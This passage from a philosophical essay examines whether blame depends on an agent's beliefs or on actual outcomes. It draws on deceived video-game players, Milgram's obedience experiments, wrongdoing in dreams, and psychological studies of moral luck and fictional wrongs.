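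He therefore does better than they do even if we punish people only for the risks they impose, whatever the results. Whether that is fair depends on what we mean by risk. He imposed none relative to the facts, but a very large one relative to his evidence. If the company had tossed a coin to decide whether to connect his console to a real drone, he would have imposed a real risk even if the console had stayed unconnected. Yet he would have known nothing about the coin and would have acted identically, so it is hard to see why it should make him deserve more punishment. Philosophers who disregard outcomes therefore still have to choose between belief and fact, because they have to decide whose information determines the risk.

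In *Criminal Attempts* (1996), Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, defends lighter sentences for failed attempts. He sees punishment as a way of communicating with offenders about what they have done. A court that gave Dum the same sentence as Dee would suggest that it made no difference whether Dum's enemy lived. By reducing Dum's sentence, the court can express relief that the enemy survived and invite Dum to share it.

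Duff's argument suits the deceived player well. He should feel guilty about what he chose and relieved about what happened, and a serious but reduced sentence could express both. The argument requires only that the outcome was less bad, so it holds even if the player is as wicked as his counterpart.

But it is doubtful whether relief can justify taking years off a sentence. The judge could say how glad everyone is that nobody died, and then impose the full term. If words are not enough, taking off a few months would express the relief. And if two people deserve equally severe punishment, a shorter sentence for one of them may give him less than he deserves, even if it expresses something true about the outcome. Duff's view is most persuasive if desert sets only rough limits, within which a court can choose the sentence that communicates best.

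### Milgram's staged shocks

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, put hundreds of people in a position rather like the deceived player's. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) describes 40 men, aged 20 to 50, who had answered an appeal for volunteers for a memory study. Each drew lots with a pleasant middle-aged man who secretly worked for Milgram. Milgram had rigged the draw so that the volunteer always became the "teacher" and the other man the "learner".

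The teacher watched the experimenter's team strap the learner into a chair and attach an electrode to his wrist. The teacher then went to another room and tested the learner on pairs of words. He had to give the learner an electric shock for each mistake, moving up one switch each time on a machine with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. The experimenter said the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage. The learner actually received no shocks.

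At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent. The teacher had to treat silence as a wrong answer. When a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter told him to go on, with growing firmness. Nobody refused before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 teachers continued to the last switch.

A teacher who believed the shocks were real was mistaking a piece of theatre for reality. His isomorphic counterpart is someone who gives real shocks in the same laboratory, under the same pressure and with the same assurance about tissue damage, not the man at the drone console. On the belief-relative view, the two are equally to blame. How much blame they deserve depends on how far the experimenter's authority excuses them both.

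Although the learner had no injury to complain of, Milgram arranged a friendly reconciliation between the two men after each session. The teacher may well have felt that he owed the learner an apology, but it would have been odd for the learner to accept one, since he had been deceiving the teacher for the past hour.

### Who believed in the shocks

All this assumes that the teachers believed the shocks were real. Milgram had some evidence that they did. After the session, he had them rate how painful the last few shocks had been on a scale up to 14, and the average answer was 13.42. Many had also sweated, trembled and stuttered.

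Later answers were less uniform. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram reports a follow-up questionnaire to people from all versions of the experiment. About 56 percent said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24 percent said they had doubts but thought he probably was. The rest said they had been unsure or had thought he probably or certainly was not.

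Gina Perry and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata, who had compared what participants said they believed with the shocks they gave. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. Perry and colleagues infer that scepticism increased obedience and belief in the learner's pain increased defiance.

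The evidence is not conclusive. Participants answered the questionnaire after learning of the deception, and a man who had pressed every switch had an obvious motive for remembering that he had seen through it. That motive alone could produce the pattern, but we would also expect the same pattern if many of those who continued had suspected that a respectable university would not torture a volunteer.

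This matters for any judgement of the 26 men who pressed the last switch. Suppose, for illustration, that 56 percent of the original 40, or about 22 men, fully believed in the shocks. The number of full believers among the 26 could then be as low as 8, if all 14 men who refused to finish were full believers, or as high as 22, if none of them were. If belief made no difference to obedience, we would expect 14 or 15, and the reanalysis suggests a smaller number. We therefore can't treat 26 of 40 as the number who were willing to torture somebody.

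Doubt does not automatically excuse the others. A man who thinks there is an even chance that the learner is in agony, and continues because he dislikes arguing with the experimenter, is risking serious harm to someone else. The grounds for doubt also matter. If a participant noticed that the pounding or the machine seemed fake, and is nearly certain that no one is being hurt, he has something like an ordinary player's excuse. If he told himself it was fake because that made the next switch easier to press, he resembles the drone pilot who ignores the notice on his console.

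The same goes for the 14 who refused. A man who walked out because he thought the learner was suffering deserves credit, even though he saved nobody, while one who had seen through the trick and left out of boredom does not. The outcome was the same for all 40 participants, so a strict fact-relative view gives no basis for distinguishing between them.

### A victim whom everyone knew was virtual

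In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Mel Slater and colleagues (2006) repeated Milgram's experiment without the deception. The learner was a computer-generated woman, and all 34 participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. As in the original, participants tested the learner on word pairs and increased the voltage after each mistake, while she protested more and more and eventually demanded to stop. Twenty-three participants could see and hear her, and the other 11 communicated with her only by text.

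All 11 in the text group gave the full 20 shocks. Of the 23 who could see and hear her, 17 gave all 20 and six stopped earlier, three of them after 19. Heart rate, skin conductance and the participants' own reports indicated that many of those who saw her reacted to some extent as if the situation were real.

On both of Cecchinato's views, these participants fall under the standard for fictional acts, because they justifiably believed that nobody was suffering and they were right. The 17 who finished were not cruel to anyone. The six who stopped did not spare anyone suffering or refuse an order to torture, though stopping may still reflect well on their sensitivity.

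Comparing 17 out of 23, or 74 percent, with Milgram's 65 percent cannot show that belief made little difference, because the learner, the setting, the number of shocks and the pressure to continue all differed, and 23 people is a small sample. To isolate the effect of belief, an experimenter would have to run the same session twice and convince only one group that the learner was a real woman, which would bring back the deception that Slater and colleagues wanted to avoid.

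People in the virtual version became physically agitated even though they knew that their learner was a computer graphic. The trembling and sweating of Milgram's teachers therefore doesn't prove that they thought the learner was in pain, though observers have often taken it as proof. To blame any one of the 26, we would need the kind of evidence that the jury had about Dlugash, and for most of them we have only how far they went and what they said afterwards.

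## Wrongdoing in dreams

Milgram needed an actor, a rigged draw and a fake shock machine to convince people that they were hurting someone. In their sleep, people come to believe such things without anyone deceiving them. Suppose a woman dreams that she pushes her brother off a cliff. She takes the cliff and her brother to be real, but he is at home in bed and comes to no harm. Her dream is *non-lucid*, meaning that she does not know she is dreaming. (In a lucid dream she would know, which would put her in much the same position as an ordinary player.)

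The belief-relative view seems to imply that if a dreamer believes she is killing somebody, we should judge her by the standard for real acts. Hardly anyone judges dreamers that way, and the fact-relative view offers a simple reason, which is that nobody died. Dreams therefore look like a counterexample to the belief-relative view, and they are far more common than cases in which someone is tricked with a games console.

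### Augustine's dreams

In *Confessions*, written around 400, Augustine tells God that he has given up sex but still dreams about it. Sexual images have no power over him while he is awake, but in sleep he takes pleasure in them and even consents to them. "Am I not myself at such a time?" he asks. He wonders whether his reason falls asleep with his senses, but objects that he often remembers his resolutions in dreams and resists. Because he wakes with a clear conscience, he concludes that he did not do these things, although he is sorry that they were in some way done in him.

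The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* takes Augustine to hold that only actions can be wrong and that dreams merely happen to us. But if he acts when he resists in a dream, presumably he also acts when he gives in. He then asks God to heal his soul so that it no longer consents to such things even in dreams, which would be a strange request if he had never consented.

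Augustine's ethics makes it hard for him to excuse himself for what he does in dreams. In *On Being Immoral in a Dream*, Matthews (1981) calls him a "strong intentionalist", someone who locates sin in what a person intends. In Augustine's commentary on the Sermon on the Mount, which Matthews cites, a sin begins with a suggestion, continues with pleasure and is complete when the person consents. If consent is enough, and the sleeping Augustine really is Augustine, then he sins when he consents in a dream. He also cannot easily plead that he could not help it, because he argued against the followers of Pelagius that nobody can avoid sin without God's help.

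Mann (1983), in *Dreams of Immorality*, a reply to Matthews, begins with the case for the obvious answer, that we are not responsible for our dreams. The critical abilities that make us responsible when we are awake seem not to work in dreams. And if we deserved blame for wicked dreams, we would also deserve praise for noble ones, but "moral credit should not come that easily". Mann also qualifies Matthews's description of Augustine, who did allow consequences to affect how serious a sin is and ranked lies in eight grades. Augustine could therefore have held that adultery in a dream is less serious than real adultery but still a sin.

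If someone connects a firefighter to an experience machine without her knowledge, she seems to deserve credit for her courage there, even though the people she rescues are as unreal as people in a dream. So if a man who donates a kidney in a dream deserves no credit, it can't be because the patient isn't real.

### The argument for dream immorality

Cowan (2023), in *Dreams, Morality, and the Waking World*, sets out the argument that dreamers sometimes really do wrong. In slightly simplified form, it has four premises:

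1. The moral quality of what people do depends entirely on factors internal to their agency, such as their intentions, beliefs and motives.
2. In some non-lucid dreams, people form intentions that would be wrong if they really formed them.
3. Dreams consist of experiences, beliefs, emotions and intentions of the same psychological type as those of waking life.
4. Dreamers are not always in a condition that exempts them from moral assessment.

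It follows that some of what people do in non-lucid dreams is open to moral assessment, and can be wrong or blameworthy.

Philosophers call the first premise *evaluational internalism*. The belief-relative view is slightly weaker, because it concerns justified beliefs and allows other things to matter. But its main support, the argument from control, also implies that results don't affect blame, so defenders of the view cannot simply dismiss the premise. They might point out that a dreamer's beliefs are often unjustified. Someone who dreams of chatting with her dead aunt and notices nothing odd has ignored excellent evidence that she is dreaming. This would not help much, because some dreams are entirely realistic, and because unjustified beliefs also seem able to make people blameworthy, as in the case of Albert, who thinks video game characters are sentient.

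The second and third premises make different claims. As Cowan explains, a person who climbs K2 *in* a dream does not climb anything *while* dreaming. But a person who intends something in a dream may really intend it while dreaming. If the third premise is true, a woman who decides in a dream to cheat on her husband really makes that decision while she sleeps. She does not physically carry it out, but a paralysed person can also make decisions without moving.

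Cowan calls the third premise the orthodox view of dreams, though many philosophers and psychologists now reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) describes evidence that dreams are at least experiences. People woken from REM (rapid eye movement) sleep report dreams about 82 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for other sleep. Lucid dreamers can signal to experimenters with eye movements agreed in advance. People with REM sleep behaviour disorder lack the usual paralysis of sleep, and may act out dreams of running or fighting off an attacker.

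These findings count against Daniel Dennett's suggestion that we might compose dreams unconsciously and experience them only as memories when we wake. But they do not show that the states involved are beliefs and intentions. A sleeper could have an experience, and even thrash about because of it, while only vividly imagining that he was in a fight.

### Driver's rejection of internalism

In *Dream Immorality*, Driver (2007) thinks it absurd that anyone could do wrong in a dream, and concludes that moral evaluation can't depend only on what is inside the agent's mind. Cowan reports her example of a person who is very kind in his dreams but neglects his duties when awake. It would be ridiculous to count the dreams in his favour. Cowan adds that if people could do wrong in dreams, we might sometimes have a moral reason to stop them from falling asleep.

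Our ordinary practice supports Driver. Mullane (1965) observes in *Moral Responsibility for Dreams* that parents may send a boy to bed without supper for announcing that he hates his father, but would not punish him for describing a dream that plainly showed the same hatred. Dreams are often about people we know, so the woman who dreamt of the cliff had a particular real person in mind. If she told her brother about the dream, he might be curious or a little hurt, but he could not demand an apology. The man whose would-be murderer shot at his empty pillow could certainly demand one.

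On Driver's theory, an act is right or wrong according to whether acts of its type systematically produce good or bad effects in the actual world. Punching a child is wrong even when it does no damage, because such acts normally do. She thinks dream acts are exempt because they have no such regular connection with the waking world.

This is a form of *externalism*, but it differs from the fact-relative view because Driver judges an act by what acts of that type usually do, not by what the particular act does. The player who fires at what he takes to be a real man on a park bench does no harm, but shooting at people one believes to be real is a type of act that normally kills. Under Driver's theory, he could therefore deserve condemnation as severe as he would under the belief-relative view. He would be excused only if the relevant type of act were something like pressing buttons in a simulation.

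Cowan uses the same difficulty to argue that Driver's theory does not clear dreamers either. If the orthodox view is right, deciding to cheat in a dream is the same type of mental act as deciding to cheat when awake, and decisions of that type systematically cause harm. Driver could reply that the relevant type is deciding to cheat *while dreaming*, which is harmless. But she needs a reason for describing the act so narrowly, besides getting the answer she wants. The dreamer's own thoughts don't provide one, because a dreamer who knew she was dreaming would be having a lucid dream.

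The unusual chemistry of the brain in REM sleep might provide a reason to excuse dreamers, but internalists could use that reason too. Kant asked whether we could will that everyone act as we propose to. If all dreamers decided to cheat in their dreams, the world would contain no less trust than it does now, so a Kantian might also be able to excuse them. Rejecting internalism is therefore either not enough to avoid the conclusion that we can act immorally in dreams, or unnecessary.

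Other externalists judge each act by its own results, as classical utilitarians do. Cowan argues that they too may have to judge dream acts, because dreams affect waking life. In one survey of 85 people, 77 percent said dreams influenced their daytime mood at least twice a year. In another study, people who dreamt of infidelity were less intimate with their partners the next day, and those who dreamt of jealousy were more likely to have conflicts.

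These effects seem too indirect to support the conclusion. The researchers who studied couples suggested that remembering a dream brings its content to mind and so changes how people behave. If so, the morning goes badly because the person had the dream, not because of what they decided in it. Cowan replies that an act can be wrong because of its indirect effects. He also cites an experiment in which lucid dreamers who practised tossing a coin into a cup got better at it when awake. Their improvement more plausibly results from what they did in the dream, but they knew they were dreaming.

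Even if we accept all this evidence, a bad mood at breakfast is much less serious than the harm of a real affair. Cowan accepts that a dreamt act may deserve a quite different judgement from its waking counterpart, and that some dreamt infidelities might even be right if they had good effects. An externalist who agreed with him would give dream acts some moral standing but would not judge them by the standard for real acts.

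### Imagined intentions

Ernest Sosa rejects the third premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that "in dreaming we do not really believe; we only make-believe". Jonathan Ichikawa also thinks that dreaming is a kind of imagining. On this theory, the woman at the cliff no more intends to kill her brother than an actor playing Macbeth intends to kill a king. She has no false belief that could make her action wrong on the belief-relative view, and her dream is closer to ordinary play than to the deceived player's game. Both philosophers think it an advantage of their theory that it does not imply that dreamers are to blame.

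The woman differs from an actor, who knows that he is on a stage and can stop. She is terrified of what she has done and may wake up with her heart pounding. Ichikawa himself holds that we cannot tell dreaming from waking experience while we are dreaming. If we can't tell a dreamer's state from belief, and she responds to it with terror, it is not obvious why it counts as imagination.

Calling dreams imaginary does not settle whether they can be wrong, since many people condemn waking fantasies of rape. Reid (2024) argues in *Dreams and Ethics* that dreams can be immoral even if the imagination theory is true, because a fantasy can be objectionable in itself or contribute to later harm. But the fantasies Cecchinato condemns are those that people actively sustain with desire or approval, and most dreams, unlike deliberate daydreams, are involuntary. Cowan thinks that a Kantian who judges only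 genuine intentions, and accepts that dreams contain none, may well avoid the conclusion that dreams can be immoral.

### Control and competence

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. Cowan lists four conditions, any one of which would exempt every dreamer if it held in every dream: the dreamer is not really the person in the dream, her waking character does not show itself there, she is not rationally competent, or she does not truly act.

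The third possibility has some scientific support. Cowan reports that the sleep researcher Allan Hobson found that brain chemistry in REM sleep is similar to that of psychosis, and wrote of dreaming: "It is a psychosis. It's just a healthy one." We normally excuse someone who attacks a neighbour during a psychotic episode, and the same excuse would cover the woman at the cliff.

Cowan replies that impaired people can still have some responsibility, and that dreamers may not all be equally impaired. Augustine's successful resistance supports this reply. If he could remember his vow of chastity and act on it, he still had some ability to reason. But this is weak evidence of competence, because he might only have dreamt that he was resisting, just as someone can dream of solving an equation and wake to find that the solution was nonsense. Cowan does not try to prove the premise, and expects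 most readers to think it the weakest of the four.

Defenders of the belief-relative view can consistently deny that an ordinary dreamer is to blame for what she does in a dream. Their main argument rests on the control principle, which gives a reason to excuse her, because she does not control what happens to her and very often does not control how she responds. She can therefore be innocent even if the results of an action never affect blame.

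### Accepting some dream immorality

Reid accepts the argument's conclusion but tries to make it less surprising. He asks why people feel so guilty about their dreams if dream immorality is absurd. He cites a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 21 percent had dreamt within the past year that they were cheating on a partner. He also quotes dreamers who knew in the dream that they were cheating and woke up feeling terrible.

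However, 23 percent of respondents in the same survey had dreamt that their partner was cheating on *them*. People sometimes wake from such dreams angry with their partner, and nobody takes their anger as evidence against the partner. Guilt on waking is hardly better evidence against the dreamer. The dreamer may still be reacting as if the dream were real. Or the guilt may be closer to Augustine's sorrow that something had happened in him, which he did not think he had done.

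Reid has a better argument for a limited class of dreams. He suggests that even if dreamers are always incompetent, they are sometimes to blame for their incompetence, because they could have predicted and prevented what they dreamt. Some people can train themselves to have lucid dreams by regularly asking during the day whether they are awake. A man who enjoys dreaming of torturing people might watch certain films every night because he knows they give him those dreams. He would be like someone who gets drunk knowing that drink makes him violent.

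But we blame the drinker largely because other people are likely to get hurt, and the man with the films puts nobody in danger. We can't fault him for arranging to do wrong in his sleep unless we have already established that what he does in his sleep is wrong. His waking choice to seek out torture for enjoyment does seem objectionable, but it would be equally so if he had insomnia and could only daydream. His case therefore supports condemning cruel fantasies more than it supports the claim that people can do wrong in dreams.

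Reid also denies that anyone could lead the double life that Driver imagines, moral when awake and immoral when asleep or the other way round. Some psychologists hold that our waking goals and values influence what we dream, which would make a complete split unlikely. This influence would also give us a reason to take dreams seriously without condemning them, since a dream could reveal something worth knowing about a person's character. Sigmund Freud thought that people must take responsibility for the evil impulses behind their dreams. Yet he regarded the story of a dream as a façade, and thought it no more worth examining for immorality than for bad logic.

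Cowan ends with the more modest suggestion that even if some dreamers do wrong, we may almost never be able to tell which ones. We would need to know how competent a dreamer was at a particular moment in her sleep. Judging dreamers could then be unjustified in nearly every case, which might partly explain why dream immorality seems absurd.

### From the dreamer to the deceived player

The player who fires at the man in the park shares only one possible excuse with the dreamer, that nobody got hurt. Unlike the dreamer, he is awake, has good evidence for what he believes, and can put the controls down whenever he likes. He also actually intends to kill someone, rather than merely imagining that he does.

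It therefore matters whether we excuse dreamers because they are incompetent or because they have no victims. We can compare the two explanations by considering people who do cause harm. One is the player's counterpart, who fires a real drone in the same circumstances. Another is a man with REM sleep behaviour disorder who, with no earlier sign of the illness, strangles his wife while dreaming that he is murdering a stranger.

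| | Nobody comes to harm | Somebody comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Awake and competent** | Deceived player: to blame | Operator of the real drone: to blame |
| **Asleep and not competent** | Ordinary dreamer: not to blame | Man who acts out his dream: not to blame |

If we excused the dreamer because she has no victim, we ought to excuse the deceived player too and blame the man who strangles his wife. Most of us would do neither. Whether someone is to blame at all seems to depend on competence and intention, so the innocence of ordinary dreamers is no objection to the belief-relative view. (This leaves open whether the operator deserves *more* blame than the player. The sleeping husband would also be in a different position if he had known about his illness and taken no precautions.)

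Dreams do not support the belief-relative view much either, because an ordinary dreamer differs from a waking killer in too many ways at once. A better test would be a dreamer who thinks unusually clearly but does not know she is dreaming. In a *false awakening*, people dream that they have woken up. Suppose a woman in such a dream could reason and control herself as well as she can when awake, and after some thought she decided to poison her flatmate to get the flatmate's share of the rent deposit. Defenders of the belief-relative view should accept that she would be as much to blame as someone who did the same while awake. That sounds absurd if we picture an ordinary dream, but much less so if we picture the deceived player. Whether anyone ever reasons that clearly without realising that she is asleep is a question for sleep research.

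## How people judge belief, outcome and fiction in experiments

Philosophers on both sides of the dispute between belief-relative and fact-relative accounts appeal to what people find intuitive. Psychologists have tested such intuitions by asking people to read short stories and rate the characters.

### Sugar and poison

Suppose Grace puts a white powder in her friend's coffee. She thinks the powder is sugar or she thinks it is poison, and it really is sugar or really is poison, which makes four possible stories. Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, used this design to compare the influence of an agent's beliefs with that of her action's consequences. Two of the stories match the cases of deception. If Grace takes poison for sugar she is like Ender, and if she takes sugar for poison she is like the player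 who thinks his game kills real people. (The second match is imperfect, because Grace's friend exists and the deceived player has no real target.)

Participants condemned agents who believed they were causing harm, even when no harm occurred. Young and colleagues also measured activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region active when people think about what others believe. It responded most strongly to these attempted harms. This suggests that people rely heavily on the agent's belief when there is no injury to judge, although we cannot learn from a brain scan whether they should.

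### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, varied what agents wanted as well as what they believed and caused. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either thinks or does not think that the heat will burn her partner's hand, and either wants or does not want to burn it. Then the heat burns the hand, or the partner happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote eight versions of each of eight stories and put them on a website. Separate groups of 160 volunteers rated how wrong the behaviour was, whether it was permissible, how much blame the agent deserved, or how much punishment. He then calculated how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained:

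| Judgement | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

(Interactions between the factors and statistical error account for the rest. The percentages depend on the stories, and outcome might have explained more if Jenny's partner had died.)

Cushman's volunteers almost ignored outcomes when they judged whether an act was wrong or permissible, but took them into account when they assigned blame. This is the reverse of G. E. Moore's view, on which outcomes decide whether an act is right but need not affect blame. It also departs from the control principle, which concerns blame. Even so, belief explained more than twice as much of the variation in blame as outcome did.

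The volunteers also treated belief and outcome as separate contributions to blame. Cushman found that people blamed an agent slightly more for an accidental injury than for no injury, even if she neither expected nor wanted it. This doesn't fit the formula suggested earlier for Nagel's view, blame = *f* × (1 + *s*), in which a bad outcome adds nothing when the agent's fault *f* is zero. Adding the contributions of belief and outcome fits better than multiplying them. If the same people judged the four cases of gaming, we would expect them to blame the ordinary killer most, then the deceived player, then Ender, and the ordinary player least.

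However, Cushman told participants what Jenny believed without telling them whether she had good grounds for it. Someone who welds metal in another person's hands and expects no injury may be careless. Ender's belief was justified, so we can't assume that people would blame him even slightly.

Cushman thinks people had good reason to give belief more weight than desire. It is wrong to serve a guest a cake that you believe is poisonous, even if you have no wish to hurt him. But Cushman thinks it isn't wrong to serve a cake that you only hope is poisonous, if you have no belief at all that it is. The first host is like a deceived player who kills only for points, and Cecchinato's view of Albert implies that both are to blame. The second host is like someone who plays an ordinary game while wishing that its victims were real. Cecchinato would criticise that player for his fantasies, so he may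 put more weight on desire than Cushman does.

In a third experiment, Cushman changed the harmless endings so that Jenny's partner lets go in time but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burnt anyway. Jenny's beliefs and desires are the same, and she still injures nobody. Yet people assigned her markedly less blame and punishment than when her partner escaped unhurt. If the same happened with games, people would blame a deceived player less for shooting a virtual copy of his neighbour when the neighbour happened to be hit by a bus that evening. Neither the belief-relative nor the fact-relative view explains this difference.

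To explain the pattern, Cushman suggests that we judge by two competing processes. In one, we start from a harm and look for the person who caused it, and in the other, we start from an action and examine the state of mind behind it. When the partner burns herself, the first process leads us to clear Jenny, because she did not cause the burn. When nobody gets hurt, that process has no harm to start from, so Jenny's bad intention determines our judgment. The theory also predicts an inner conflict when we judge people like Ender, who cause harm innocently, and Cushman notes that the brain scans showed signs of conflict only for accidental harms.

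Lack of control seems to affect praise differently from blame. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) review the research in *Mental states* and report that people sharply reduce blame when a harmful outcome was outside the agent's control, but do not reduce praise in the same way when a helpful outcome was. People may therefore judge the firefighter in the experience machine, who saves nobody, less generously than the argument from control implies they should.

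### Comparing cases side by side

Cushman's volunteers each saw only one version of any story, so they couldn't notice that the versions differed only by luck. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery let people compare two versions of a story that resembles Nagel's example of the baby in the bath. Two mothers, Anna and Beth, each tell their two-year-old son to stand beside the bath, then leave the room for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna returns to find her son dead in the water, while Beth finds hers standing where she left him.

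In one study, 196 participants each read about only one of the mothers. Those who read about Anna gave harsher ratings for wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment. Another 95 people read about both mothers, and the vast majority said that the mothers were equally blameworthy and that their actions were equally wrong. Their judgements about punishment still depended more on the outcome than their other judgements did.

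This fits poorly with Nagel's claim that the parent can state two different verdicts before knowing how the story ends. People who read both endings are in much the same position, and most of them give the same verdict for both. They may do so partly to appear consistent, especially since everyone rated Anna first and Beth immediately afterwards. But Kneer and Machery also review studies that asked people about moral luck as a general principle, and between 63 and 90 percent rejected it.

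In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń argue that the outcome matters so much when people see only one story because, after an event, people tend to think it was always likely. They ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants in total. In the first, a strawberry farmer called Ms Russel houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She believes it won't flood this year and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. Half of the stories end with a dry season, and the others with a sudden flood that kills a worker and his two children.

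After reading about the flood, people rated a flood as more probable and were less willing to agree that Ms Russel had good reasons to expect none. These differences explained most of the extra blame she received, and the rest was not statistically significant, though with 169 participants the study could have missed a small direct effect of the outcome. They explained only about a third of the extra punishment, so people also punished the outcome itself. Kneer and Skoczeń found that the best remedy was to have an expert state how probable the harm had actually been.

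This finding creates a problem for testing intuitions about Ender. He and the pupil on the genuine simulator are supposed to have equally good grounds for believing that they are playing a game. But readers who learn that Ender wiped out a species may decide that he ought to have suspected something. They would then blame him more because they no longer considered his belief justified, and a defender of the belief-relative view could agree with their reasoning.

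Nobes and Panagiotaki studied a mistake more like Ender's. A man with a bat or a gun unintentionally kills a suspected intruder, who turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. In an experiment with 300 participants, the victim's identity only slightly affected ratings of wrongness, blame and punishment, while participants' judgments of the man's negligence affected all three substantially. Someone dies in both versions, however, so the experiment compares a bad outcome with a worse one. The difference between a massacre and a finished game might affect ratings more.

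None of this explains why people blame failed attempts less than successful ones. When Jenny expects and wants to burn her partner's hand, people do not blame her for carelessness, so hindsight cannot increase their blame by making her seem careless. Cushman still found that people blamed her less when her partner escaped the burn. We can therefore learn little about the deceived player and the real killer, who both intend a death, from experiments in which people compare a careless mother or driver with a luckier one.

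### Age and culture

According to Kupfer and colleagues, three-year-olds often blame accidental and intentional harm equally. From about four or five, children begin to call accidents less naughty, but the punishments they recommend depend on outcomes until around seven. Adults distracted by another task judge accidents more harshly, though they still recognise them as accidents. Distraction does not seem to change how they judge failed attempts.

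Kupfer and colleagues give a reason to be wary of treating judgment by outcomes as a childish habit that adults fall back on when they can't think properly. Small children are harsher about accidents that involve a lack of care, so they may understand that someone meant no harm but believe that people should be more careful. People over 60 are also harsher about accidents than younger adults, and they too are more inclined to see negligence. These age groups may disagree more about how much care we owe one another than about whether results matter.

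The weight people give to intentions also varies between societies. Kupfer and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Barrett and colleagues, in which people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to the agent's state of mind than people in eight small-scale societies did. In some Pacific societies, people hold that nobody can really know another person's thoughts, and observers have reported that disputes there focus on what someone did and what resulted. This may be because two families can more easily agree that a man caused a death than on whether he meant to.

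Barrett and Saxe later warned against dividing societies into those that consider minds and those that ignore them, because the importance of intentions varied across situations in every society. The differences between societies are still large enough that a philosopher who writes "most of us would excuse Ender" should say who "us" refers to. These differences do not show that excusing him is merely a local custom, since people in some places may have noticed something morally important that people elsewhere overlook.

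### Real and fictional wrongs

The harm in these experiments all befalls people who are real within the stories. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla (2017), in *Imagining wrong*, studied how people judge wrongs that are themselves fictional. They begin with *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, a game full of drug dealing and violence. Most major retailers eventually stopped selling it because players had discovered a hidden scene of consensual sex between clothed characters. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla suspected that people forgive fictional harm more readily than fictional "impurity", meaning bizarre or taboo uses of the body that hurt nobody else.

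Their first experiment used 250 students at an English university, and the other four each used about 300 to 500 people recruited online in the United States. Participants read about someone who did something in real life, imagined it, watched it in a film or, in the later experiments, did it in a video game. In one story, Sam shouts at his girlfriend because she has not had time to put on make-up before a date. In the game version, he makes his character shout at the character's girlfriend. In one of the stories about impurity, Sam has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking and eating it.

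Across the experiments, people were more lenient towards fictional harm than real harm, but fiction made much less difference to their judgements of impurity. In the third experiment, the average wrongness rating for impure acts was 4.01 out of 7 when they were real and 3.49 when they were fictional. In the fifth, fictional harm scored near 2 and fictional impurity close to 4. Video games softened people's judgements most and imagination least. Fiction also reduced people's anger at harm far more than their disgust, so disgust tended to be the main remaining reaction to fictional harm.

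These ratings support Cecchinato's description of ordinary morality, since people apply a double standard but do not exempt fiction altogether. It is less clear how well the ratings support his explanation, which appeals to consequences for real wrongs and mainly to the player's mind for fictional ones. In the fourth experiment, ratings of the agent's character and likely future behaviour fully explained the small difference that fiction made to impurity. They did not fully explain its larger effect on harm, part of which may arise simply because the real act hurts somebody.

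Cecchinato also appeals to what players desire. In the fifth experiment, participants judged how far Sam's behaviour showed that he really wanted to do the act. These judgements did not explain why people were less forgiving of fictional impurity, but ratings of Sam as immoral or abnormal did. This is only indirect evidence about the gamer's dilemma, because the impure acts in these stories had no victims and participants did not rate virtual murder or virtual child abuse.

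Beliefs may matter even when people judge impure acts. Earlier researchers had reported that people pay less attention to intentions when an act is disgusting, but Kupfer and colleagues say this difference disappears in newer studies, which give readers equally clear information about intentions in both kinds of case. They compare the disgust to our horror at seeing a stabbing. We feel it whether or not the stabber meant to do it, but we condemn him much less if he did not.

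Players' feelings do not simply follow their beliefs either. Hartmann argues in *The "Moral Disengagement in Violent Videogames" Model* that players know a character isn't real but can still feel as if they are hurting somebody. He cites an experiment in which players felt less guilt about fighting monsters than about fighting human characters. In another, players felt guiltier about attacking opponents who had committed a minor offence than about attacking those who had done something terrible. Nobody got hurt in any of these games and all the players knew it, so neither the facts nor the players' considered beliefs about results can explain the differences in guilt. The players seem to have reacted to who deserved what *within the story*, the perspective Cecchinato calls internal.

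### What ratings can settle

Cecchinato argues against Nichols that describing our attitudes does not justify them. This objection applies equally to surveys that favour Cecchinato's own view, so Ender might be innocent even if 95 percent of people blamed him.

Surveys can, however, show that a philosopher is wrong about what people think. Someone who defends moral luck by saying that we all blame the unlucky mother more must explain why most people don't when they consider both mothers together. Surveys can also give us a reason to distrust an intuition. Kupfer and colleagues describe an American study in which strong partisans made less allowance for accidents and good reasons when the wrongdoer belonged to the other political side. That pattern is a poor basis for a theory of blame, and if hindsight produces much of the extra blame for bad outcomes, that blame is also poor evidence for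 moral luck.

But discrediting one argument for moral luck does not refute moral luck itself. Michael Moore could still point out that the outcome affected people's views about punishment even after Kneer and Skoczeń had allowed for hindsight. His opponents could reply that people may recommend punishment to deter others or comfort a victim's family, and not only because the offender deserves it. Participants gave only a rating from 1 to 7, so we cannot tell which of these reasons they had in mind.

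### Separating belief from fact

In Sabo and Giner-Sorolla's stories, agents always know whether their acts are real. When the scenario changes from Sam shouting at his girlfriend to Sam playing a game, his belief and the facts change together, as they do for players in the Voodoo Video Game. So we cannot tell from the ratings which change makes people more lenient.

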